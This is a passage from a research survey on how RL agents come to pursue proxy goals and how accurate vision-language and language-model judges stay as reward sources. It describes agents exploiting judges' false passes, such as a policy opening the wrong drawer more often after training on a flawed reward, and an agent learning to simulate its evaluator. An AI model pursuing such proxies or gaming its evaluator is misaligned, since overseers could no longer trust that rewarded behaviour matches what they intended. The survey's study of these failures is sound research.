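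Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found a problem that the margin of error doesn't cover. The program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels with large mazes, this made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They describe the original result as relatively weak because the agent often couldn't see one of its two options. For the mouse, the experimenter should check the images that the policy receives, since the cheese may be visible in the judge's larger images but missing from those.

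The two researchers repeated the test in simpler mazes where both objects were always visible, with 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem. An experimenter who tested only the green line might have concluded that these agents had learned to recognize shape.

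Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead traced much of the behaviour to how computers store colour. An image has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent could learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green values, because both worked in training. An agent that relied on the red values would easily detect the yellow gem but struggle to detect a pure green line, while one that relied on the green values could detect both. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. Some of the remaining variation came from agents that seemed to have learned something about shape as well.

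The appearance of the training mazes can also affect which goal an agent learns. When black backgrounds replaced the textured ones in both training and testing, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. All the groups of mice should therefore train with the same textures.

Some goals are rare, which is another reason to test many agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A sample of eight would probably not include such an agent.

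### Goals that were useful in training

A proxy goal can also be a step towards the intended one. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the keys-and-chests game, where only opening chests earned a reward, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen, which it could not collect. This behavior is easier to explain if the agent had learned to pursue keys than if it was planning poorly for opening chests.

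Shah and colleagues designed a similar test in which an agent collected apples while avoiding monsters. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it. One agent trained in runs of only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the monsters were often gone partway through, but this agent kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained in longer runs.

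A held-out environment should remove whatever made the proxy useful. The same group gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknowns, where it had to ask for the value of each unknown before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

In the monster game, the agent's behaviour was between what the two rival goals would produce. Its interest in shields fell once the monsters had gone, but by less than it should have. A mouse might similarly go to the cheese when the cheese is close and to the corner otherwise. The experimenter can check this by starting with the cheese near the mouse and moving it farther away in successive mazes, and should report how often the mouse chooses each target at each distance.

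### When the actor and critic disagree

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested these explanations with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right every time, which supports the explanation that it was trying to move right.

The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward to help train the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin, and found no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been seeking the highest estimate, it would have stopped there or come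 back, but it did neither. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards.

Inferring the mouse's goal from its critic could seriously mislead an experimenter. The critic is part of the agent and learns to predict the judge's rewards, so a high estimate in an empty corner also does not show that the judge would pass a run ending there.

A larger maze could test the mouse in a similar way. If all the training mazes were 15 squares wide, the experimenter could use one 25 squares wide and see whether the mouse stops where the old corner would have been, goes to the new corner, or finds the cheese. The larger maze would also look different, so other mazes 25 squares wide, with the cheese in the new corner, would be a useful control.

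### The agents-and-devices test

The probes described so far compare goals that somebody thought of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a more general test of whether a system's behaviour is easier to explain by a goal or by fixed reactions. The paper calls a system an agent if an observer describes it by what it optimizes, and a device if the observer describes it by how it maps inputs to outputs.

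Langosco and colleagues' small-grid test for goal-directed behaviour is a version of this. For a trajectory τ, they calculate:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ | d)

Here R is a possible goal, d is a possible device, and η is the weight given to each one in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is:

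P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)]

In their grid world, an agent heading for a particular square took a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise made a mistake. The calculation averaged over all values of ε between 0 and 1. A device could react only to the kind of square in front of it. Orseau and colleagues used a similar world but let devices also use the direction of the last move. They counted about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices, including one that followed walls.

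The table gives the results for four kinds of run. Smaller values in the middle columns mean that the explanation fits better.

| Kind of run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Loses competence away from a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
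| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The experimenters scripted these runs on a 20 × 20 grid rather than taking them from trained networks. To simulate a loss of competence, the script moved the mouse at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorized route. The results confirm that the calculation separates clear cases, but a trained mouse that navigates some parts of a maze well and others badly would be harder to classify.

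The experimenter can also use this method to compare two named goals. Suppose a mouse makes n moves, with four possible moves each time and exactly one that is best for the goal. If k of its moves are best, the formula from Orseau and colleagues simplifies to:

p(τ | goal) = (1/3)^(n − k) / [(n + 1) C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of n. In a hypothetical run, an agent makes ten moves. All ten are best for reaching the corner, but only four are best for reaching the cheese. The run is about 153,000 times as probable under the corner goal as under the cheese goal.

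That ratio exaggerates the evidence because the model can count one mistake many times. If the mouse makes one wrong turn into a long corridor, perhaps because it failed to see the cheese, all its later moves in that corridor also count against the cheese goal. It is safer to treat each run as one piece of evidence and to use many mazes.

In larger environments, the experimenter would have to work out the best moves for a great many possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues note that choosing a useful set of goals and weights is generally hard. The answer also depends on those choices, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. Someone studying the mouse can restrict the calculation to a few rival goals, but should then report them with the result.

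### Preferences that survive later training

Brown and Young tested a much longer list of probes. They trained agents in small mazes for 3 million steps to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 12 had only this training and 96 trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal. Each probe contained two objects from a set of 24, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

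They summarized the choices with Elo scores, which also rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 400-point lead for A corresponds to the agent choosing it about 91% of the time. The researchers set the score for reaching neither object to zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends to leave an object alone. When fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the rest with about 90% accuracy, leaving out pairs where the agent's preference was weaker than 10 percentage points.

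That accuracy is good evidence that the agents were not behaving randomly in the new mazes. The experimenter could test the mouse with cheese, a yellow sponge, a yellow lamp and an empty corner in all six possible pairs. If the resulting scores predict the mouse's choices in other mazes, they describe its preferences in more detail than a single test of cheese against corner.

The agents' earlier training continued to affect these preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature but produced a weaker preference for the new one than training on the second goal alone. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained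 only on the red cross.

Brown and Young also built a model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. When fitted to all their data, it correctly predicted about 88% of the clear preferences. A version that used only the last training stage was correct for 77%, and one that used every stage but not their order was correct for 87%. Earlier training therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the stages made only a small difference on average. Order mattered more when two goals shared a feature. That is a concern for the mouse, because the cheese is in the corner in most of its training mazes.

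Many judges are introduced after the agent has had other training. Gumbsch and colleagues' agents could draw on a policy trained from demonstrations, and Nait El Barj and Sautory switched to their GPT-4-based reward after two-thirds of training. If all the demonstrations show cheese in the top-right corner, a mouse may favour that corner before the judge supplies any reward. Comparing this mouse with one trained from scratch on the simulator's reward would not isolate the judge's effect.

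Every group in such an experiment should therefore begin from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the network partway through training. The groups should go through the same stages in the same order and for the same number of steps, with only the intended difference in reward or maze mix. To include several random seeds, the experimenter can produce several checkpoints and give a copy of each to every group. Running the probes on the checkpoints before the judge's stage will show which preferences the network already had. Another group that starts from scratch can show how much the earlier training matters.

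The size of these effects may differ for the mouse. Brown and Young used one network design and one training method, and trained each agent with a single random seed. But they used many combinations of goals, so the general pattern is unlikely to come from a few unusual agents.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even a large set of probes can't identify a goal uniquely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments in its training environment. The patients' blood pressure also affects the outcome. An observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

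The AI could represent the causes of the disease in at least two ways that match everything the observer has seen. Under one, the expected outcome is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second, on a scale where 1 is best. Under the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The observer therefore can't predict the AI's choice from its past behaviour, even though the observer knows its objective. For the mouse, the goal is also uncertain.

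Bellot and colleagues find that an observer can sometimes rule out particular decisions. Roughly speaking, this is more likely if the new condition was common in training. A mouse trained with α = 0 has never been in a maze with the cheese away from the corner, so its training runs give little evidence of what it would do there. Each new probe can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behavior in it.

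A probe can give a clear result and still leave other explanations open. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red values could reveal it, and expected this to prevent misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. A mouse that runs to the top-right corner in every probe might be seeking that corner or the open square farthest from the start. If those were the same place in every maze, the results would support both explanations equally.

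The experimenter should therefore say which goals were compared when reporting a conclusion. For example, the probes can support the claim that the mouse preferred the corner to the cheese in mazes where it could reach both. They don't support the broader claim that the mouse wants to reach the corner, because some untested goal might fit the same choices.

When a pretrained model supplies the reward, it is especially difficult to rule out that a mouse has learned to seek whatever its judge would pass. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that an agent trained on a fallible evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training was correct. A probe like the one with the yellow sponge can test whether a mouse has learned this goal, but the experimenter first has to measure the judge's errors in held-out mazes to find something that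 it wrongly passes.

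## How accurate vision-language judges stay in new conditions

With random sampling turned off, a frozen judge always gives the same verdict on the same video, but it may be less accurate when the maze has new textures or the mouse has new habits. Researchers have measured such losses mostly on robot videos. An experimenter can use their figures to decide what to check, but still needs to test the mouse's judge separately.

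### What balanced accuracy measures

Most studies of yes/no judges report balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares: the true successes that the judge passes and the true failures that it rejects. In terms of the miss rate m and the false-pass rate f, it is:

B = ½[(1 − m) + (1 − f)]

A judge that always answers yes has m = 0 and f = 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A judge that always answers no also gets 50%, and one that answers at random gets 50% on average.

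Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even for a useless judge if most test cases have the same answer. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives the example of RoboFAC-7B, a model tuned to detect robot failures. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, but about 80% of the videos in that test showed failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same collection, it labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, was 53%.

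Balanced accuracy also shows how much a judge's errors weaken the reward. The errors multiply the cheese-seeking mouse's advantage over the corner-seeking one by 1 − m − f, which equals 2B − 1. If B is 90% in the distinguishing mazes, 80% of the advantage remains. At 75%, half of it remains, and at 60%, a fifth.

Judges with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. A judge at 75% might accept every success but also half of all failures, or it might reject every failure but also half of all successes. The first judge could make a corner-seeking mouse look successful, while the second could make a cheese-seeking mouse look as if it had learned the wrong goal.

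### New behaviour and new tasks

In an early measurement from 2023, Du and colleagues tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on about 547,000 human-labelled runs in a simulated house. They compared it with a detector built for that house.

| What was new in the test | Tuned Flamingo | Purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| The runs | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| The agents and their behaviour | 85.0% | 85.4% |
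| The agents and the tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

These are balanced accuracies. Human raters reached only about 88% because they sometimes disagreed, so by that standard both detectors did well on familiar tasks. Accuracy did not drop when only the agents were new, but it dropped a lot when the tasks were new, for example when a detector trained on runs in which agents arranged objects in an arc or a triangle had to recognize a square.

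On the new tasks, the tuned Flamingo scored more than 9 percentage points higher than the comparison model, mostly because the comparison model did no better than chance. If a judge had a balanced accuracy of 59.3% in the mazes that distinguish the mouse's possible goals, the cheese-seeking mouse would keep less than a fifth of its advantage. Du and colleagues wanted a fuller study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a detector as a reward.

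The mouse's judge is always asked the same question, so new wording is not a problem. But if the experimenter replaces "cheese" with "strawberry" for a second experiment, the old error rates no longer apply.

The 85.0% for new behaviour is more encouraging, but it covers only what the new agents happened to do. An agent that learns from a judge's reward will do more of whatever the judge passes. Luo and colleagues saw how much this can matter in a second version of their drawer experiment, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards. On runs pooled from before and after further training, Robometer, the frozen judge, still scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time. When the failure was a run that opened the wrong drawer, the success got the higher score only 37% of the time.

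### New cameras and objects

Du and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm that inserted gears into a basket or removed them. The detectors learned from videos taken by a camera at the front of the basket. They were then tested on videos from a camera at the back, and on videos from the front camera with extra objects in the basket. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over three gear sizes.

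| Detector and task | Original conditions | New camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Flamingo, inserting | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Tuned Flamingo, removing | 84% | 77% | 84% |
| Purpose-built, inserting | 99% | 61% | 82% |
| Purpose-built, removing | 98% | 71% | 93% |

Flamingo lost much less accuracy than the purpose-built detectors, which fell almost to chance on some tasks with the new camera. But with extra objects in the basket, the purpose-built detectors were still about 10 points better at recognizing removal, because they had started far ahead. The test under the original conditions also included the training runs, so some of the apparent loss may come from unfamiliar runs rather than the camera.

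A camera view can also leave out evidence that the judge needs. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a test of 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for whether each view shows enough to judge the task. The test measures whether a judge's score rises when the robot makes progress and falls when something goes wrong. It summarizes the results with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real changes that the judge detects with the share of its reported changes that are real.

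Nearly every judge had a lower average F1 for rises and falls when the view was poor. RynnValue-4B, a model trained to estimate the time left until a task is complete, dropped from 0.57 to 0.45. None of the judges could report that it couldn't see enough. Even when a video showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared two frames at a time reported progress.

Extra camera views can help, but a judge may not combine them correctly. Several judges in the survey improved when they received separate images from other cameras, but their answers also changed depending on which camera came first. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a run in which a robot's gripper never closed on the grapes. The grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, received all three views and judged the run a success.

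Cropping the video is another option. Navasardyan and colleagues had one copy of Gemini 3 Flash find the part of the image needed to answer the question and another copy judge only that part. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On one simulated source, the crops improved Gemini's balanced accuracy by almost 11 points, but the same crops made no difference to Gemma's.

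In a large maze, the cheese may take up only a few pixels, so cropping the image around the mouse's final position could make the cheese easier to recognize. Cropping might also make it harder for the judge to rely on the top-right corner, since less of the maze would be visible. The experimenter would have to freeze the cropping method along with the rest of the judge and measure the error rates again.

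### New robots and domains

A change of domain usually alters many things at once. Du and colleagues' most varied test used Ego4D, a set of videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras during ordinary tasks such as washing dishes and gardening. The tuned Flamingo reached 99% balanced accuracy on its training videos but 62% on new ones.

Current judges are better but still far from reliable. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts at robot tasks from 14 public sources, two of which were simulated. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged or edited failures. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, the same as GPT-4's in Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze.

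Accuracy varied widely around the mean. Gemini reached 0.90 on ordinary tabletop tasks but only 0.60 on precise assembly, where no other judge did better. The judges were most reliable when they could tell success from failure by which object had moved. They did little better than chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. Whether a mouse is touching cheese also depends on contact, although this can be clearer in a simulator's images than a peg's position is in camera footage.

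*RoboReward* reports similar variation on a test of 2,831 robot videos. A thousand of them come from real policy evaluations with natural successes and failures. For most of the others, the researchers took successful demonstrations and created failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short, so that the video no longer showed the instructed task being completed. A person checked every label. Each of 22 models graded the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success), and the main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one.

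GPT-5 had a mean error of 0.81 overall, but its error was 0.28 on one source and 1.17 on another that used the same kind of robot arm. The robot alone can't explain that difference, and because the tasks and cameras both differed, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Navasardyan and colleagues examined judges' errors informally and also found no sign that accuracy depended on the type of robot.

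Tuning a judge to detect failures does not guarantee better results in a new domain. All five specialized detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they were tuned from, although the difference was tiny for two of them. Guardian, one of the five, beat its base model on the two sources its developers had created, but on the other eleven its mean balanced accuracy was 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the base model.

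The results for RoboReward-8B seem to conflict. In its developers' test, tuning reduced the model's mean error from 0.89 to 0.67, the lowest of all 22 models. In FailBench, tuning lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.675 to 0.619. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. FailBench includes 100 videos from RoboReward's own test, half with the top grade and half with a grade of 2 or 3. On those videos, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher balanced accuracy than RoboReward-8B (0.86 against 0.71), but on the full set of grades, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had a larger mean error (0.92 against 0.67).

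A judge can therefore give grades that are close to correct on average and still be worse at telling finished tasks from unfinished ones. An experimenter who plans to use a yes/no reward should test the judge's yes/no verdicts at the threshold used in training.

### Which failures judges pass

*RoboReward* describes three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. In one run, a robot failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave only 2. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave 5 while the robot was still holding the toy above the towel.

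The researchers also asked the model to describe the videos. For the closed drawer, the description included a firm grasp and a pull that the video did not clearly show. For the open drawer, the description ended before the robot had grasped the handle. Because the model both added and omitted events, making the judge stricter would reduce false passes but increase misses.

Navasardyan and colleagues argue that judges tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this mainly on the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it produced before its answers. Gemma often identified the doubtful detail correctly and then passed the run anyway. They read the reasoning for only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and say their observations are not statistically supported. They also measured the reasoning's length, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464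 for right ones. The errors therefore don't seem to come from too little reasoning, though harder cases may also produce longer reasoning.

One part of their test contains 30 staged failures and no successes, so it measures false passes directly. Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of them, GPT-4o 47% and Gemma 27%. RoboReward-8B passed all 30. RoboFAC-7B passed none, but it called nearly everything a failure. In a separate comparison with the most deterministic settings available, Gemini passed 43% of the same videos, so settings can affect a judge's verdicts. Thirty videos are too few for precise rates, but judges clearly differ in whether they tend to pass failures or fail successes.

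How the question is posed can also shift the balance between the two errors. Liang and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol either two frames at a time or the whole sequence. With pairs of frames, it detected 36% of real setbacks, and 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. With the whole sequence, it detected 24%, but 74% of its reports were correct. A missed setback resembles a false pass because the robot keeps credit it should have lost, while a falsely reported setback resembles a miss.

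Some kinds of failure are harder for judges to detect than others. In Liang and colleagues' test, general-purpose models detected drops fairly well but barely responded when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Some specialized judges responded to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half of them. The researchers point out that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues also found, in their informal reading, that judges often missed wrong placements. They thought judges mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object.

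Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment is an exception. Robometer's developers recommend treating a run as successful when the model's estimated probability of success is above 0.6. By that rule, 73% of the runs that opened the correct drawer counted as successes, as did 89% of those that opened the wrong one. If we count only the wrong-drawer runs as failures, then m = 0.27 and f = 0.89, so the balanced accuracy is 42% and 1 − m − f is −0.16. An agent rewarded by this rule would, on average, earn more for opening the wrong drawer than the right one. The drawers differed mainly in their position, which may be harder to check against an instruction than an object's colour.

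A judge can do well on average and still have a problem like this. In the survey's test, Robometer was one of the judges that seldom gave a failed run a final score as high as a typical completed run's. Yet in the drawer task it passed most of the runs that opened the wrong drawer. In Luo and colleagues' trials on a real robot, a policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of runs before training and in 24% after training in simulation on Robometer's rewards. After training on the simulator's correct reward instead, the rate was 10%.

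### Whether the false passes match a proxy goal

Many of these mistakes reward behaviour that usually comes just before success. The toy monkey was above the towel but not on it. In another run, Gemma labelled a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. An agent that learned to get close to its target could therefore earn a lot of reward from such a judge without completing the task. It might learn this early, because random movements bring it near the target more often than they complete the task.

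Elapsed time is another possible proxy. Liang and colleagues looked at runs that suffered setbacks or ended incomplete. In most of those runs, nearly two thirds of the judges gave scores that followed elapsed time more closely than progress. A reward based on such scores could favour long, busy runs. The risk is smaller when a judge gives one verdict at the end. The best judges in the survey gave their highest final score to the most complete run in at least three quarters of the tasks, compared with fewer than half expected by chance.

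An off-the-shelf judge is most likely to wrongly pass the mouse when it stops beside the cheese without touching it. The judge is less likely to pass a run to an empty corner because, unlike the mouse, it was not trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so it has no obvious reason to associate the corner with success. A judge tuned on labelled runs from those mazes might well make that association, and so might one whose prompt the experimenter refined using those runs.

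Both possibilities are easy to test. The experimenter can script runs that end one square from the cheese, in an empty corner, beside another yellow object, and in an ordinary part of the maze, then calculate f separately for each ending. If the judge passes 2% of the runs to an empty corner but 40% of those that stop beside the cheese, its errors give little support to the corner goal. They would support the goal of getting close to the cheese, which the experimenter should then include in the list of rivals. The probes would need mazes where getting close to the cheese and touching it require different routes, for example with the cheese behind a low wall that the mouse can see over.

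Balanced accuracy averages over all the successes in a test, so it would not show whether a judge misses more successes away from the corner. The experimenter still has to calculate m separately for different parts of the maze.

### Whether more accurate judges train better agents

A judge that is more accurate on recorded videos usually, but not always, trains better agents. *RoboReward* trained simulated robots on three tasks, using judges saved at different stages of tuning. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on new videos and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83.

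The average grading error on 2,831 videos was 0.67 for RoboReward-8B and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The RoboReward paper then trained a real robot on two tasks and tested each policy in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Placing the toy monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

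Rewards from the more accurate judge worked better on both tasks, although a person's rewards worked best. With two judges and 20 trials per policy, this is only modest evidence of a general relationship between a judge's accuracy and the results. The simulated judges were also versions of one model, so they may have differed more in the number of errors they made than in the kind.

Small differences in accuracy may have little effect. Du and colleagues used each of their detectors to select successful demonstrations for a robot to copy. When inserting a large gear, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials with the selection made by Flamingo, which had a balanced accuracy of 95%, and in 33% with the selection made by the purpose-built detector, which had a balanced accuracy of 99%.

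Success rates are also an incomplete measure of which goal an agent has learned. As in the drawer experiment, a judge could help more mice reach the cheese while making more of the rest pursue one particular wrong goal.

### Whether larger judges are more accurate

The evidence on whether larger models make better judges is mixed. In early studies, Rocamonde and colleagues tested CLIP and Baumli and colleagues tested similar judges, and both groups found that larger models gave better rewards. Du and colleagues suggested only that they might. Liang and colleagues conclude from the test in their survey that larger models score about the same as smaller ones in the same series. The table compares their results with those of the other recent tests.

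| Models and source | Parameters (billions) | Measure | Results, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (*RoboReward*) | 3, 7, 32, 72 | Mean grading error (lower is better) | 1.61, 1.17, 1.14, 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (*RoboReward*) | 4, 8, 30 | Mean grading error (lower is better) | 1.03, 0.89, 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking (Navasardyan and colleagues) | 2, 4, 8 | Balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 0.53, 0.65, 0.69 |
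| Robo-Dopamine (Liang and colleagues) | 3, 8 | F1 for setbacks (higher is better) | 0.20, 0.21 |
| VLAC (Liang and colleagues) | 2, 8 | F1 for setbacks (higher is better) | 0.17, 0.17 |
| RynnValue (Liang and colleagues) | 4, 8 | F1 for setbacks (higher is better) | 0.24, 0.24 |

The studies measured different abilities. The first three rows concern the result of a whole run, while the last three concern changes from one second to the next. A larger model might be better at recognizing a finished task but no better at noticing a brief setback.

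That can't be the whole explanation. Liang and colleagues also measured how well final scores ranked runs by completeness, and among the four pairs of small and large models in the same series, the larger one did better in two and worse in two. The kind of model may matter more. Qwen is a general-purpose family, while the models in the last three rows learned their scoring from robot data. If the labels in that data treat elapsed time as progress, a larger model trained on them can learn the same mistake. The survey makes a similar point about adding training data without changing how the labels are made.

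The survey's own results for general-purpose models seem to give more support to the idea that larger models judge better. On the ranking of final scores, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct order and 0 means no relationship, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.65, Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.56 and Haiku 5.5 scored 0.33. Anthropic sells these as tiers of one family but doesn't publish their sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. In *RoboReward*, the lower-tier GPT-5 mini had a smaller grading error than GPT-5.

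In the Qwen results, the clearest gains come from replacing a very small model. Moving from 8 to 30 billion parameters did not change Qwen3-VL's grading error, which fits Gumbsch and colleagues' finding that a 32-billion-parameter version trained robots no better than the 8-billion one. The model's generation also mattered, as Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters graded more accurately than the older Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion.

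An experimenter choosing a judge for the mouse should therefore start with a recent general-purpose model of moderate size and compare it with a larger one on the same scripted runs. If the larger model passes as many of the runs in which the mouse stops beside the cheese as the smaller one does, it adds little to this experiment for its extra cost, even if it scores higher on a robot benchmark.

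## How accurate language-model judges stay in new conditions

A language-model judge reads text instead of watching a video. Often it scores an answer to a question or compares two answers. For an agent that acts over many steps, the judge may read a log of each action and its result, sometimes with screenshots. It may also compare two logs and choose the better run. GPT-4 did this in Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze, and it slightly favored whichever run came second.

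A log of the mouse's positions would not mention the wall textures, so new textures could not mislead a judge that reads only the log. The mouse can change only where it goes, but when the agent is itself a language model, it writes much of what the judge reads. Training pushes its wording, the length of its answers and what it claims to have done towards whatever earns reward. The judge's conditions therefore change during training even if the experimenter changes nothing.

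### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new answers from that of new questions. They collected answers to olympiad-style maths problems from older language models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and from newer ones, which solved 42–50%. Each test case was a problem with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer both times, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

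Three open-weight models were tuned as judges. The table shows accuracy on problems outside the tuning data for judges tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour good outputs (here, correct verdicts) over bad ones.

| Judge | Answers in the test | Before tuning | Tuned on older answers | Tuned on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 30.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
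| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Older | 33.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Newer | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Newer | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

All the judges tuned on older answers did worse on newer ones. The same models were already 3 to 5 points worse on newer answers before any tuning, so outdated tuning data can't fully explain the drop. Tuning on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on the newer answers by 4 to 7 points and lowered it on the older ones by at most about 2 points.

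A judge's accuracy can fall more on unfamiliar questions than on newer answers. When Mistral-24B was tuned and tested on older answers, it scored 76.6% on unseen answers to problems from its tuning data and 68.6% on answers to unfamiliar problems. Its scores on these two sets were almost equal before tuning, so the unfamiliar problems were not simply harder. On a second collection, of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the same judge lost 3.6 points on unfamiliar questions and less than 1 point on newer answers.

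For the mouse, the maze corresponds to the question and the run to the answer. An experimenter who tunes a judge on labelled runs from the training mazes should therefore test it on runs from other mazes and from later in training. The study may understate the risk that the judge is less accurate on later runs, because none of the study's models had learned from the judge's rewards.

### A different model, prompt or subject

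*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful. The researchers and hired labellers rated 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models, which had received 100 harmful requests on different subjects, either plain or in one of several altered forms. The researchers compared four judges' verdicts with the human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and prompt type. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

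The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of prompt type and the model answering. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly judged about 45% of outputs when Llama-3.1-8B answered plain requests and about 58% when Gemma-27B did. A prompt type whose outputs were hard to judge for one model could be easier for another, so an experimenter can't separately measure the effects of changing the model and changing the prompt type, then add them.

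Moving the threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output from Llama above a random harmless one with a probability of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the prompt type, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy also varied by subject and by individual request. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, though some of that gain comes from choosing the requests by their results.

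These figures understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use because, to save effort, people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already classified as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. But training on a judge's rewards selects outputs in a similar way, because the agent learns to produce more of the outputs that the judge approves.

### Agents that use websites and computers

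*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by four language-model agents. The runs cover multi-step web tasks such as shopping and filling in forms. The paper reports precision, the share of a judge's passes that are true successes, and recall, which is 1 − m.

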